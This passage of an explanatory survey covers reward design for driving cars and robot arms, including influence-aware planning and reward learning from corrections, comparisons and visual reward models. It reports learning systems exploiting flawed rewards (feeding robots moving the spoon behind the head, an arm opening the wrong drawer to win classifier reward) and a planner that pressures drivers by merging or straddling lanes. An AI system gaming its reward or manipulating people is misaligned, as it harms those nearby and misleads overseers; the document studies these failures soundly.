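For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway. Surely almost everyone would prefer the parked car. The table shows the undiscounted returns for five of the nine rewards they could test.

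| Driving task | Crash halfway | Parked | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving in the CARLA simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Town driving with high-level manoeuvres | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
| Intersection with a clear view | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

Only the last two rewards pass. (For the crash in the crowd, the paper prints −515.71, which leaves out the part of the penalty that depends on speed. The value here includes it and agrees with the break-even point in the paper.)

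The first CARLA reward gives 1 point per metre of progress. Total damage to the car subtracts 0.00002 points, equivalent to 0.02 millimetres of progress, and swerving fully into the other lane during the crash subtracts 2. The main loss from a crash is the progress the car can no longer make, which is about 500 points at the halfway mark but only 10 when the car is 10 metres from its destination.

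Discounting discourages caution here. The discount factor was probably 0.99 with steps of a tenth of a second, so waiting for one second reduces the value of all later rewards by almost 10 per cent. Pulling out immediately would therefore give the car a higher expected reward if it added less than about 9 percentage points to the risk of crashing.

The third check converts each break-even point into distance. Under the intersection reward, driving scores higher on average than parking as long as the car crashes on fewer than about one trip in six. Trips are only about 20 metres long, so the break-even point is one crash every 110 metres. For the strictest reward, the one for crowds, it is one crash every 1.02 kilometres. Knox and colleagues estimate that drunk drivers aged 16 and 17 in the United States travel about 2,000 times that distance between crashes.

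This comparison makes the rewards look somewhat worse than they are. A kilometre made up entirely of intersections is more dangerous than an average kilometre of driving, and one of the nine rewards came from a racing game. But without the racing game, six of the remaining eight rewards still rank a crash above parking, and difficult roads are unlikely to explain a factor of 2,000.

Shaping causes less obvious problems. One reward penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who was behaving unpredictably. Eight of the ten papers studied closely used shaping, and none of the eight separated it from the true reward or discussed whether it preserved the best policy. Tuning the weights by trial and error is also unreliable, because weights that produce good driving with one algorithm and training length may fail if either changes.

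### Cars that never move

Raising the crash penalty lowers the break-even probability, but it can also stop a car from learning to drive. Suppose s is 1, c is 100,000, and an untrained car crashes on half its trips. It loses about 50,000 points per trip on average, and nothing if it stays parked. It soon stops setting off, so it gets no more practice and never learns to drive safely, even though safe driving would earn more than parking.

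Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that can already drive reasonably well, or with a small collision penalty that gradually rises to its true value. They treat the smaller penalty as temporary shaping. The true reward stays the same, and the final policy has to satisfy it.

Neither remedy helps if the reward doesn't include progress, because staying parked is then the best policy. *DriveMind* (2025) tested a reward that only penalized collisions, and one standard algorithm trained on it settled at speeds near zero. Another reward, which combined a term for smooth driving with large safety penalties, produced comfortable but often overly cautious driving.

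### Driving rewards in 2025

Driving rewards are still typically weighted sums, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025). The survey advises designers to define success first and then add only the terms they need, since extra terms make the weights harder to tune and may conflict. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in CARLA, lists terms for reaching goals, heading in the right direction and steering smoothly, plus a small bonus for every step without a collision. A parked car also receives that bonus, so the designer has to make sure that driving yields more reward than staying parked.

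*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) builds on the idea behind the second check. It evaluates a reward by its *alignment*, or how well it preserves people's preferences. Some earlier measures compared a new reward with one already known to be correct, but designers of driving rewards seldom have one.

The choice of test matters more when rewards are written automatically. *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (2025) generates code for driving rewards and evaluates the resulting policies by their success rate. The generated reward may well penalise collisions, but the success rate counts both a crash and a safe stop as failures, so in effect c is 0 and the break-even crash probability is 100 per cent. A car that arrives on 60 per cent of trips and crashes on the rest would score higher than one that arrives on 55 per cent and otherwise stops safely.

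### Planning through another driver's response

On a real road, the probability of a crash depends partly on how other drivers respond, but a break-even calculation treats it as given. Automated cars have traditionally predicted where other cars will go and kept out of their way, which tends to make the automated cars drive defensively. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) instead had the car account for how its own actions would change what a driver did.

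Their car calculates a short plan that maximises its reward, carries out the first step and then plans again, rather than learning to drive by trial and error. It models the human driver as another reward maximiser. In *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, Sadigh (2017) lists the terms of the driver's reward as staying on the road, keeping to the middle of the lane, driving near the speed limit, following the direction of the road and avoiding collisions. The researchers inferred the weights of these terms from one person's driving in a simulator.

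If u_R is the car's plan, u_H the driver's and x_0 the starting situation, the driver's predicted response is

u_H*(x_0, u_R) = the u_H that maximises R_H(x_0, u_R, u_H)

and the car chooses

u_R* = the u_R that maximises R_R(x_0, u_R, u_H*(x_0, u_R))

The car's choice is therefore an optimisation problem with another nested inside it. Game theorists call this a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader moves first and a follower chooses the best response. The model assumes that the driver can anticipate the car's plan over a short period and doesn't try to influence the car in return.

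To improve its plan, the car needs to know how a small change would affect its reward, both directly and through the driver:

dR_R/du_R = ∂R_R/∂u_R + (∂R_R/∂u_H)(∂u_H*/∂u_R)

The last factor is the driver's reaction. Because the driver's plan is already the best response, the slope of R_H with respect to u_H is zero, and differentiating that condition gives

∂u_H*/∂u_R = −(∂²R_H/∂u_H²)⁻¹ (∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R)

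Here is a simplified example. A driver wants to travel at 30 metres per second but loses reward for going fast as the car moves over in front:

R_H = −(h − 30)² − 10rh

where h is the driver's speed and r is how far the car has moved into the lane, from 0 to 1. The second derivative is −2 and the mixed derivative is −10, so the reaction is −(−10)/(−2) = −5. If the car moves over completely, the driver slows to 25 metres per second. The car can now plan as though it had a control for the driver's speed.

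### What the cars did and how people responded

Some of the car's reward functions directly rewarded an effect on the other driver. When rewarded for slowing the driver down, the car merged in front. When the reward depended on the driver's position, it straddled two lanes so that the driver moved to a third. When rewarded for letting the driver go first at an intersection, it reversed slightly. Nobody programmed these manoeuvres or told the car what they would communicate.

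The car also merged in front of people when it was rewarded simply for reaching its destination quickly. A poster by Sadigh and colleagues contrasts this with a car that treats the driver as a moving obstacle and merges behind. A car can therefore make people brake even if its designer wrote no reward term for doing so.

Sadigh tested the three direct effects on ten people with at least two years' driving experience, who drove in a two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In the control condition, the automated car's reward covered ordinary good driving. The experimental conditions added a term for the intended effect.

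| Intended effect | Result compared with the control condition | Statistical test |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the driver down | Lower squared speed | F(1, 160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001 |
| Move the driver left or right | Movement in the intended direction | F(2, 227) = 55.58, p < 0.0001 |
| Let the driver cross first | More drivers crossed first | χ²(1, 129) = 106.41, p < 0.0001 |

These tests are good evidence that the car could influence people in the simulator, but they don't measure how large the effects were. People also didn't behave exactly as the model predicted. The study had only ten participants and one human-driven car on the road at a time, so it can't show how the planner would perform in dense traffic or with a wider range of drivers.

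The planner also ignored the risk that the driver wouldn't brake, because it planned only for the driver's most probable response. Including that risk makes merging a gamble like the one at the start of this section. If the reward is 1 for a successful merge and −0.5 for a crash, merging has a higher expected reward than giving up even when the driver fails to brake more than half the time. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, 2018) later presented a planner that looks further ahead and can use uncertain models of how people decide. The crash penalty must still be large enough for that uncertainty to affect the planner's choice.

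### Rewarding a car for testing a driver

Drivers differ, so Sadigh also had the car estimate what kind of driver it was facing. The car keeps a *belief* b, a probability for each type of driver, and earns reward for becoming more certain:

r = λ(H(b_t) − H(b_{t+1})) + r_R

H is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty, r_R is the ordinary driving reward, and λ sets how much the information is worth.

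Suppose the car thinks a driver is equally likely to be attentive or distracted. If it stays in its lane, both types drive on and it learns nothing. If it edges over, an attentive driver brakes 90 per cent of the time and a distracted one 10 per cent. Whether or not the driver brakes, the car is then 90 per cent sure of the driver's type. Its uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, and it earns a reward of 0.53λ.

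*Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) reports that active testing identified types of driver significantly better than passive observation and improved efficiency. The test can be dangerous because the distracted drivers it is meant to detect are also the least likely to react in time. The ordinary reward still penalises collisions during the test, so safety again depends on the size of that penalty.

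### Coordination, manipulation and coercion

Drivers constantly influence one another, and they could hardly merge in heavy traffic otherwise. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* argues that cars that account for this influence in their planning are more assertive, more efficient and, in many settings, safer. A car that always gives way may wait indefinitely at a busy junction, and other drivers may learn to take advantage of it.

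Influence is easiest to defend as coordination when it gives the other driver accurate information and leaves them with a reasonable choice. Manipulation works by misleading someone, and coercion by making the alternatives much worse. A car that reverses at an intersection and then waits is coordinating, since it accurately signals that the other driver can go. Edging over only to see whether someone brakes is closer to manipulation, because it suggests a merge that the car may not be planning. Straddling two lanes to force someone into a third is mild coercion. Merging in front of someone can be coordination if the gap lets them adjust gently, or coercion if the gap is so small that they must brake or crash.

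The planner's equations don't make these distinctions. The driver's reward helps the car predict the response, but a loss to the driver doesn't count as a loss to the car. One remedy would be to charge the car for leaving the driver worse off:

R_R′ = R_R − μ × max(0, R_H⁰ − R_H)

where R_H⁰ is the reward the driver would have had if the car had stayed in its lane and μ is the price of the driver's loss. Helping the driver is free under this rule. However, the driver's reward in Sadigh's model has no term for being frightened, just as distance-based discomfort penalties miss much of what pedestrians feel. The baseline also needs care. If the car has the right of way, it shouldn't have to compensate a driver for not being able to cut in.

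A limit on how hard the other driver has to brake would be simpler. Suppose the driver is going 5 metres per second faster than the merging car and takes one second to react. With a gap of 20 metres, 15 metres remain when braking begins, and the driver has to brake at 5²/(2 × 15), or about 0.8 metres per second squared. With a gap of 10 metres, the figure is 2.5. A limit of 2 would allow the first merge and forbid the second. The car should also be able to avoid a collision if the driver doesn't brake at all. Sadigh's experiments rewarded the car for influencing drivers and tested neither safeguard.

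A separate penalty for misleading people would be harder to write, because the car would need a model of what the other driver believes about its plan. Sadigh's model assumes that the driver anticipates the plan correctly. A designer could at least remove the reward for gathering information, or let the car test other drivers' reactions only while making a merge it already intends to complete.

### When drivers get used to the car

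People may give way the first time a car edges towards them but not the twentieth. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) examined existing methods that assume a person always responds to the same robot behaviour in the same way. In online and in-person studies, these methods influenced people as intended over a handful of interactions but failed as people adapted. Diplomacy players similarly stopped accepting repeated excuses from the AI player Cicero.

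Sadigh's online estimation wouldn't fully solve this. It lets the car work out which type of driver it has met, but it assumes that the car's behavior doesn't change that type. A driver who brakes for the car at first may later learn that it backs off if ignored. If the car still expects the driver to brake, it will underestimate the crash risk. Updating the model would correct the estimate, but it could also lead the car to merge more aggressively to make the driver brake again. A limit on how hard others have to brake would restrict that escalation even as the model changed.

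## Robot arms that infer their reward from a person's corrections

Sadigh's car estimated a driver's reward to predict what the driver would do. A robot can also infer a person's reward in order to adopt it as its own. This suits a household robot arm, because people differ in how they want a job done. Few could write a reward function, but they can push the arm when it does something they don't like.

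### Why a push is evidence

Robot arms that work near people commonly use *impedance control*, which makes the arm behave as though springs held it to its planned path. A person can safely push the arm aside, but it returns to the path when they let go. If the arm is carrying a mug too high above a table, the person has to hold the arm down for the whole movement.

*Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) argued that when a person pushes a robot arm, the push is usually a correction and the arm should learn from it. Pushing takes effort, so someone who pushes probably expects a better result. Since the arm was already following the best path under its reward, the push suggests that the reward is wrong.

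They write the reward as

r = θ · φ − λ‖u_H‖²

Here φ is a list of *features*, measurable aspects of the task such as the cup's height or tilt, and θ is a list of weights, one for each feature. The first term is the weighted sum of the features. The second penalises the person's effort, where u_H is the push and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The person knows the right weights and the robot has to infer them.

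To do so, the robot needs a human model. Bajcsy and colleagues assume that people choose their pushes imperfectly but tend to prefer those that raise the return. If ξ_R is the robot's planned path, ξ_H the path the person seems to want and R the total of θ · φ along a path, then approximately

P(ξ_H | ξ_R, θ) = exp(R(ξ_H) − R(ξ_R) − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²)

Suppose the person's path scores 2 points more than the robot's under one set of weights and the same as the robot's under another. The push is then e² (about 7.4) times as likely under the first set. If the robot treated pushes as random disturbances, they would be equally likely under every set of weights, and the robot would learn nothing from them.

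### From a push to a new path

The robot responds to a push in three steps:

1. It bends the planned path in the direction of the push: ξ_H = ξ_R + μA⁻¹U_H. U_H is the push at the moment it occurs and zero at all other times. The matrix A⁻¹ spreads the shift smoothly along the path while keeping both ends fixed, and μ sets its size.
2. It adds up each feature along both paths and moves the weights by the difference: θ_new = θ + α(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)). Φ stands for the totals and α for the learning rate.
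3. It plans the best path under the new weights and follows that for the rest of the task.

Suppose an arm carries a cup from one shelf to another, 60 cm above a table, along a path of five points. The reward has two terms. The first is a feature for closeness to the table, equal to 1 minus the height in metres, and its weight starts at 0. The second subtracts the squared distance between each point and the next, which favours a straight line, and its weight stays fixed at 1.

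The person pushes the cup down by 20 cm at the third point. A common choice of A makes the shift shrink linearly towards the ends, so the second and fourth points drop by 10 cm. Total closeness rises by 0.4. With a learning rate of 0.5, the weight on closeness becomes 0.2.

| Path | Heights at the five points, in cm | Total closeness |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | 60, 60, 60, 60, 60 | 2.0 |
| Bent by the push | 60, 50, 40, 50, 60 | 2.4 |
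| Replanned with a weight of 0.2 | 60, 45, 40, 45, 60 | 2.5 |

The replanned path is lower than the bent path at the fourth point, which the robot has not reached yet. A second push of the same size would raise the weight to 0.4 and lower the middle of the path to 20 cm.

The robot could instead follow the bent path without learning any weights. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) compared the two approaches in a simulation where a person wanted a cup of coffee kept away from a laptop. A robot that only bent its path needed more corrections and more effort from the person, because each push changed the path only locally. A robot that learns weights also applies a correction elsewhere in the same task, so if a person lowers the cup over one table, the robot will also carry it lower over a second.

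### Two studies with a real arm

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method with ten people and a seven-jointed Kinova arm that carried a cup. The arm made a different error in each of the three tasks, either tilting the cup, carrying it too high above a table or passing over a laptop. To measure the arm's errors, the researchers chose the correct behaviour and showed it to participants beforehand. Each person tried each task twice with the learning method and twice with ordinary impedance control, for a total of 120 attempts of 15 seconds each.

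With learning, people used less force and spent less time pushing, and the arm's path was closer to the intended one (p < 0.0001 for all three). They also rated the arm on seven-point scales, where higher is better:

| What people rated | Impedance control | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| It understood what I wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| It needed little correction | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| It worked with me | 1.80 | 4.80 |
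| Its response was easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 |

The difference in the last row is not significant. People could teach the arm without knowing what it had learned. One participant said that after a hard enough push, the arm seemed to "fall into another mode".

This was an easy test of the learning rule because the reward for each task had only two features, one for velocity and one for whatever the person had to correct. The arm never had to infer which of several features a push was meant to correct. In practice, a push often changes more than one feature. Someone who presses a cup towards the table may also tilt it, and the rule above would then lower the weight on keeping the cup upright as well.

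Losey and colleagues therefore tried changing only the weight of the feature that the push had affected most. In a study of 12 people, this rule produced fewer updates in the wrong direction than the original rule, and when both height and tilt needed correcting, the final weights were closer to the right ones. When only the height was wrong, the new rule protected the tilt better but learned the height less accurately. People did not spend less time or use less force on their corrections under the new rule, although they reported having to undo fewer mistakes.

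### When no feature explains the push

Both rules assume that the person cares about something on the list of features. Suppose the arm in the worked example has learned a weight of 0.2 on closeness and now holds the cup at an angle, but has no feature for tilt. The person twists the cup upright and in doing so lifts it by 5 cm. The total closeness of the bent path falls by 0.1, so the weight falls to 0.15. The robot then carries the cup 5 cm higher in the middle of the path and still tilts it. If the person tries the same correction again, the robot will carry the cup even higher.

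Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, have the robot first judge whether any known feature explains the push. The robot works out the smallest push u* that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push:

β = k / (2λ(‖u_H‖² − ‖u*‖²))

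where k is the number of joint torques in a push. β is the robot's confidence in its interpretation. Suppose someone pushes with a strength of 5. If they push almost straight down, a push of 4.9 might have lowered the cup as much, and the squares differ by about 1. If they mostly twist it, a push of 1 might have had the same effect on height, and the squares differ by 24. Confidence is then about 24 times lower.

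The robot uses β to estimate the probability p that a known feature explains the push, and scales the update by it:

θ_new = θ + αp(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R))

When p = 1 this is the original rule, and when p = 0 the weights don't change. With p = 0.1, the twist above would lower the weight on closeness by 0.005 instead of 0.05. To relate β to p, Bobu and colleagues recorded single pushes from 12 people whose intentions they knew.

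They then ran a study with 12 more people, who corrected either the cup's height or its tilt. In half of the tasks, the robot had no feature for what they were correcting. The researchers measured *regret*, which here is the difference in features between the path the arm followed and the correct one.

| | Robot had the feature | Robot lacked the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Regret compared with the original rule | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) | Lower (p = 0.001) |
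| Total movement of the weights | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) | Less (p = 0.0025) |

Participants also reported less unintended learning, but they didn't rate the robot as better at understanding or completing the task. This makes sense, because a robot without a feature for tilt can't learn from pushes alone to keep a cup upright. It can avoid learning the wrong thing, and Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot with low confidence could also stop and ask what the person meant.

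The robot can still be confident in a wrong inference. In another test, 12 people guided an arm by hand to show it how to keep a cup away from their bodies. The robot had features for the table and a laptop but none for the person. From one starting position, some paths also happened to avoid the laptop, so the robot inferred from them with high confidence that people wanted to protect the laptop. Adding features makes this kind of mistake more likely, because some wrong combination of them will usually fit a single demonstration. More varied demonstrations help because a wrong explanation is less likely to fit them all.

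Low confidence can also come from a poor model of how people push, which the method can't distinguish from a missing feature. Someone with shaky hands might correct the right feature inefficiently, and the robot would partly ignore their corrections. All the participants in the correction study were between 18 and 30, so it provides little evidence about such users.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

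A designer who writes the whole reward by hand can also leave something out. If the designer tests the cup-carrying arm on a bare table, a reward that forbids passing over laptops and one that ignores them would produce the same behaviour in the test. The written reward is therefore good evidence of how the arm should cross a bare table, but almost no evidence of how it should act around a laptop.

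Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, turned this idea into a method. They assume that a designer tends to write weights w̃ that lead to good behaviour in the training environment M̃, as judged by the true weights w*:

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × E[w* · φ(ξ)])

The expectation is over the paths ξ that a robot would take in M̃ if it followed the written weights. β is the designer's assumed skill. The robot uses Bayes' rule to compute a probability for each possible set of true weights.

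Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their method on simulated robots in a grid called Lavaland. The designer's reward guided a robot to a target over dirt and grass. The training maps contained no lava, but the test maps were 5 per cent lava. Because no weight on lava would have changed the robot's behaviour in training, the robot remains uncertain what that weight should be. Suppose weights of −10, 0 and +10 are equally likely. Their average is 0, so a robot that maximises its expected reward will drive straight across the lava. The researchers instead had the robot plan for the worst weights in a sample drawn from its estimates, so it treated lava as −10 and went round.

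Robots that planned this way avoided the lava reliably when they had a direct indicator of each type of terrain, while robots that took the written reward literally often drove into it. The method also worked well when the designer instead fitted the reward to raw readings of 50 numbers per square. All the robots did worse when the reward relied on a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target.

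A robot that plans for the worst case also avoids pleasant surprises, such as a pot of gold. The tests used small grids and simple weighted sums, and involved no human designers. The errors of a real designer, or of a language model that writes reward code, may be less regular than the formula assumes.

Later methods use more evidence from designers. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets them write a separate reward for each training environment and combines these into one estimate of the true reward. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), by Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, the robot asks the designer to choose between reward functions, picking the questions that should reveal the most about the true one. This did substantially better than the original inverse reward design method in test environments.

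### Learning from comparisons

People can also compare behaviours directly. In *preference-based reward learning*, a person watches two attempts at a task and picks the better one. If A and B are the attempts and r(A) and r(B) their total rewards, the usual model is

P(B preferred to A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If B's total is 1 point higher than A's, the person should choose B about 73 per cent of the time. If the totals are equal, the person should choose each half the time. A learning algorithm adjusts the reward function, often a neural network, to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. A push is similar evidence, since it suggests that the person prefers the bent path to the planned one.

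A robot trained on a reward that predicts people's choices well can still perform badly. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed this on three simulated tasks. They used a known true reward, not real people, to generate 52,326 comparisons, and fitted a reward to those comparisons. They then trained one set of robots on the fitted reward and another on the true one.

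| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a point | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded attempts brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. If the spoon's position is measured in centimetres from the mouth, with positive numbers in front and negative numbers behind, the true reward is highest at 0. A reward that keeps rising as the position decreases ranks almost all the recorded attempts correctly, but it is higher at −10 than at 0. Robots trained on the learned reward moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

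The failure came from the learned reward, not the training algorithm. The algorithm found behaviour that scored 277 under the learned reward, while robots that fed the person properly scored 124. Under the true reward, that behaviour scored −27 and proper feeding scored 129. Training had led the robots into situations that the examples never covered.

Tien and colleagues call this *causal confusion*, which means relying on something that accompanies the real cause in the data. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls it *reward confusion* when it occurs in reward learning.

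Irrelevant inputs make the learned reward worse. In the reaching task, the true reward depended only on the distance to the target and the size of the robot's movements, but the learner also received joint angles and speeds. Robots trained on the resulting reward folded up the arm and spun it. Removing the irrelevant inputs improved performance drastically, and adding them back lowered it almost in proportion to their number. Errors in the stated preferences also made the learned reward worse, so comparisons by real people could well give worse results than these.

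Bobu's robot failed because it had too few features, but the feeding reward went wrong because it had extra ones. A designer therefore can't make a learned reward safe by including everything the robot can measure. Widening the range of examples helps more. A few comparisons between a spoon at the mouth and a spoon behind the head could expose that error. Since designers may not think of that case in advance, Tien and colleagues point to methods that keep collecting feedback during learning, which could show people what the robot has started to do.

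### Several people and several robots

All these methods infer one reward, but people who share a kitchen may want different things. Suppose one person pushes the cup down by 20 cm and another later pushes it up by 20 cm. In the worked example, the weight on closeness rises to 0.2 and then returns to 0, so the first person has to correct the robot again. Bobu's confidence estimate would not reveal the conflict, because each push is an efficient way to change a known feature.

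Comparisons also hide disagreement between people. If six people in ten prefer a low path and four prefer a high one, the fitted rewards for the two paths differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The difference would be the same for one person who chose the low path 60 per cent of the time. A robot trained on this reward takes the low path every time, which may be harmless for someone undecided but disappoints four people in ten. Storing separate weights for each person would avoid this, provided the robot could tell who was present and had a rule for when several people were there together.

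One person may also have to teach several robots. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) points out that people in that situation often need to make several connected corrections. The methods above treat each push as independent evidence, which can mislead a robot when one push only makes sense together with the next.

Copying the learned weights to other robots would save effort, since features such as the cup's height mean the same thing for any arm, but the weights may need adjusting for robots with different bodies. In the worked example, a weight of 0.2 lowers the cup by 20 cm when the movement penalty has a weight of 1. If a heavier arm had a movement penalty of 2, the same weight would lower the cup by only 10 cm, and the person would have to push again.

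## Measuring rewards and enforcing limits on physical robots

A robot arm can work out the height of a cup it is holding from its joint angles, but it has no similar way to measure whether a memory card is fully in its slot or whether it has just opened the right drawer. A simulator can check both because it stores the position of every object. On a physical robot, the designer has to estimate the reward from camera images and other sensor readings, and training favours any behaviour that makes the estimate high, even when the estimate is wrong. A physical robot can also injure someone while it is still learning, and a penalty is applied only after the injury.

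### A success classifier for each task

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained robot arms entirely on real hardware. With their system, Human-in-the-Loop Sample-Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning (HIL-SERL), the arms learned to insert memory cards, assemble a shelf and knock one block out of a Jenga tower with a whip. The study later appeared in *Science Robotics*, according to Tech Briefs.

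The reward is 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise. For most tasks, it comes from a *success classifier*, a small neural network that sorts camera images into successes and failures. To collect examples, an operator steers the arm through the task and clicks a button when it succeeds. About 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure are usually enough, and collecting them takes around five minutes. The classifiers were 95 to 99 per cent accurate, depending on the task.

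Even a low error rate can often produce false rewards, because the classifier judges many images in each attempt. In the memory card task, an attempt lasts up to 100 steps of a tenth of a second. Suppose the classifier mistook 3 per cent of failure images for successes, at random. An arm that never inserted the card would then have a 95 per cent chance of collecting a reward in a full-length attempt. Real errors aren't random and probably cluster around particular situations, such as a card resting on its slot at an angle that looks right. Training can steer the arm towards those situations. The researchers therefore recorded extra examples of images that the classifier might get wrong.

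The reward had no shaping terms, because designing them takes a long time for each task. Besides the reward for success, there was only a small penalty for using the gripper in tasks that involved grasping. There was no bonus for speed, but discounting had the same effect. With the discount factor of 0.97 per step used for the memory card, a success 4.8 seconds away is worth 0.23 at the start of an attempt, and one 8.3 seconds away is worth only 0.08.

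### What the operator does

A reward that is almost always 0 gives an untrained robot nothing to learn from. The arms failed at all three tasks that the researchers tested without human help. HIL-SERL therefore usually starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations. The operator then watches the arm practise and takes over with a hand controller when the arm gets stuck or is about to do something it can't recover from.

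These corrections give the learner examples of useful actions, which it evaluates with the same reward it uses for its own actions. The pushes in Bajcsy and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, changed the reward. Half of each batch of training data comes from stored demonstrations and corrections, and half from stored recent practice. Short corrections work best, because if the operator keeps taking over for long stretches and finishing the task, the learner overestimates how promising the earlier situations were.

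The table compares HIL-SERL with imitation learning, which copies the operator's actions and doesn't use a reward. In most tasks, the imitation method had the same number of attempts as HIL-SERL and a similar amount of correction. Instead, it had 50 demonstrations for Jenga and 200 for object flipping. Success rates come from 100 trials per task.

| Task | Training time | Success, imitation | Success, HIL-SERL | Seconds per attempt, imitation and HIL-SERL |
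|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 h | 29% | 100% | 8.3, 4.8 |
| Pick up and insert a USB plug | 2.5 h | 26% | 100% | 13.4, 6.7 |
| Fit the top panel of a shelf | 1 h | 35% | 100% | 8.9, 2.4 |
| Fit a car dashboard with two arms | 2 h | 41% | 100% | 20.3, 8.8 |
| Fit a timing belt with two arms | 6 h | 2% | 100% | 9.1, 7.2 |
| Whip out a Jenga block | 1.25 h | 8% | 100% | Not given |
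| Flip an object in a pan | 1 h | 46% | 100% | 3.9, 3.8 |

Even after a hundred successes in a row, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3 per cent, which would matter on a production line. Luo and colleagues also tested the arms in fairly controlled conditions, where starting positions usually varied by a few centimetres, and not in unstructured surroundings. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) objects that systems of this kind have to learn the whole task at once and don't explicitly prepare for changes in what the cameras see.

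The corrections helped more on some tasks than on others. With 200 demonstrations and no corrections, success fell to 48 per cent for the memory card and to zero for the dashboard, but stayed at 100 per cent for flipping.

The main drawback is the time it takes from the operator. Someone supervised the training of the 12 separate policies, which took almost 24 hours in total. Tech Briefs reports that robots learned to assemble a motherboard within one to two hours, but that job combined four policies that took 6.25 hours to train.

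Resets take up much of this time. In some tasks, a programmed movement put the objects back after each attempt, but five tasks needed a person to do it. The timing belt policy trained on 108,000 steps, with at most 200 per attempt, so the operator had to reset the belt at least about 540 times. Those steps add up to three hours of robot movement, half of the session. For Jenga, a person also scored all 500 attempts by eye because that task had no classifier.

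More recent work reports the operator's effort as a result. *ReF-HIL* (2026) compares a newer method with HIL-SERL on five physical tasks and measures human intervention as well as success and efficiency.

### Reward models for many tasks

A *visual reward model* is meant to judge many tasks without new training, whereas a success classifier works for only one. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) built two such models and tested them against others. Each model receives a video of an attempt and a written instruction, and gives a score from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion).

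Most existing robot recordings show successes, so a model trained on them has few failures to learn from. The researchers turned successes into failures by changing the instruction, so that a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. They also cut videos short, so that the robot appeared to stop halfway. When they left these examples out of training, their smaller model's average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points.

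They tested 22 models on 2,831 recordings whose scores people had checked. Their larger model had the lowest average error, 0.67 points. Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which was designed for robotics, had an error of 0.91, and the worst model had an error of 1.61. No model was good everywhere, and even the best one was off by 1.39 points on recordings of one two-armed robot.

Models with the same average error can make very different mistakes. A model that is one point off in two thirds of cases and otherwise correct has an average error of 0.67. So does a model that is exactly right five times out of six but gives a complete failure the top score the sixth time. The second model is much more dangerous to train on, because the robot can learn to repeat that failure.

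Lee and colleagues then trained a physical arm with three sources of reward. Each success rate in the table comes from 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward's larger model | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The arm clearly learned something from the larger RoboReward model's rewards, without anyone scoring its attempts. It did worse than with human rewards, but with so few trials the difference could be due to chance. In simulation, a reward model's accuracy on recordings also correlated strongly (0.83) with the success of policies trained on its rewards. That supports testing reward models on recordings first, but success rates alone don't show what the robot does when it fails.

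### Opening the wrong drawer

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from HIL-SERL's, examined those remaining attempts. The team told a simulated arm to open the middle drawer and trained it on scores from a visual reward model called Robometer. Across five training runs, the average success rate rose from 17 to 27 per cent, but the arm also opened the wrong drawer in 25 per cent of attempts, up from 14. When the team trained the same policy on the simulator's exact record of task completion, the success rate rose to 31 per cent and the wrong-drawer rate hardly changed.

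Logging the real success rate separately, though usually good advice, wouldn't have revealed this problem because that rate was rising too. Checking the reward model's overall accuracy wouldn't have helped much either. Given a random success and a random failure, Robometer scored the success higher 85 per cent of the time. That figure fell to 54 per cent when the failure involved the wrong drawer, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance.

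The team then ran the trained policies on a physical arm without further training, with 120 trials in each condition.

| Reward used in simulation | Right drawer, physical arm | Wrong drawer, physical arm |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
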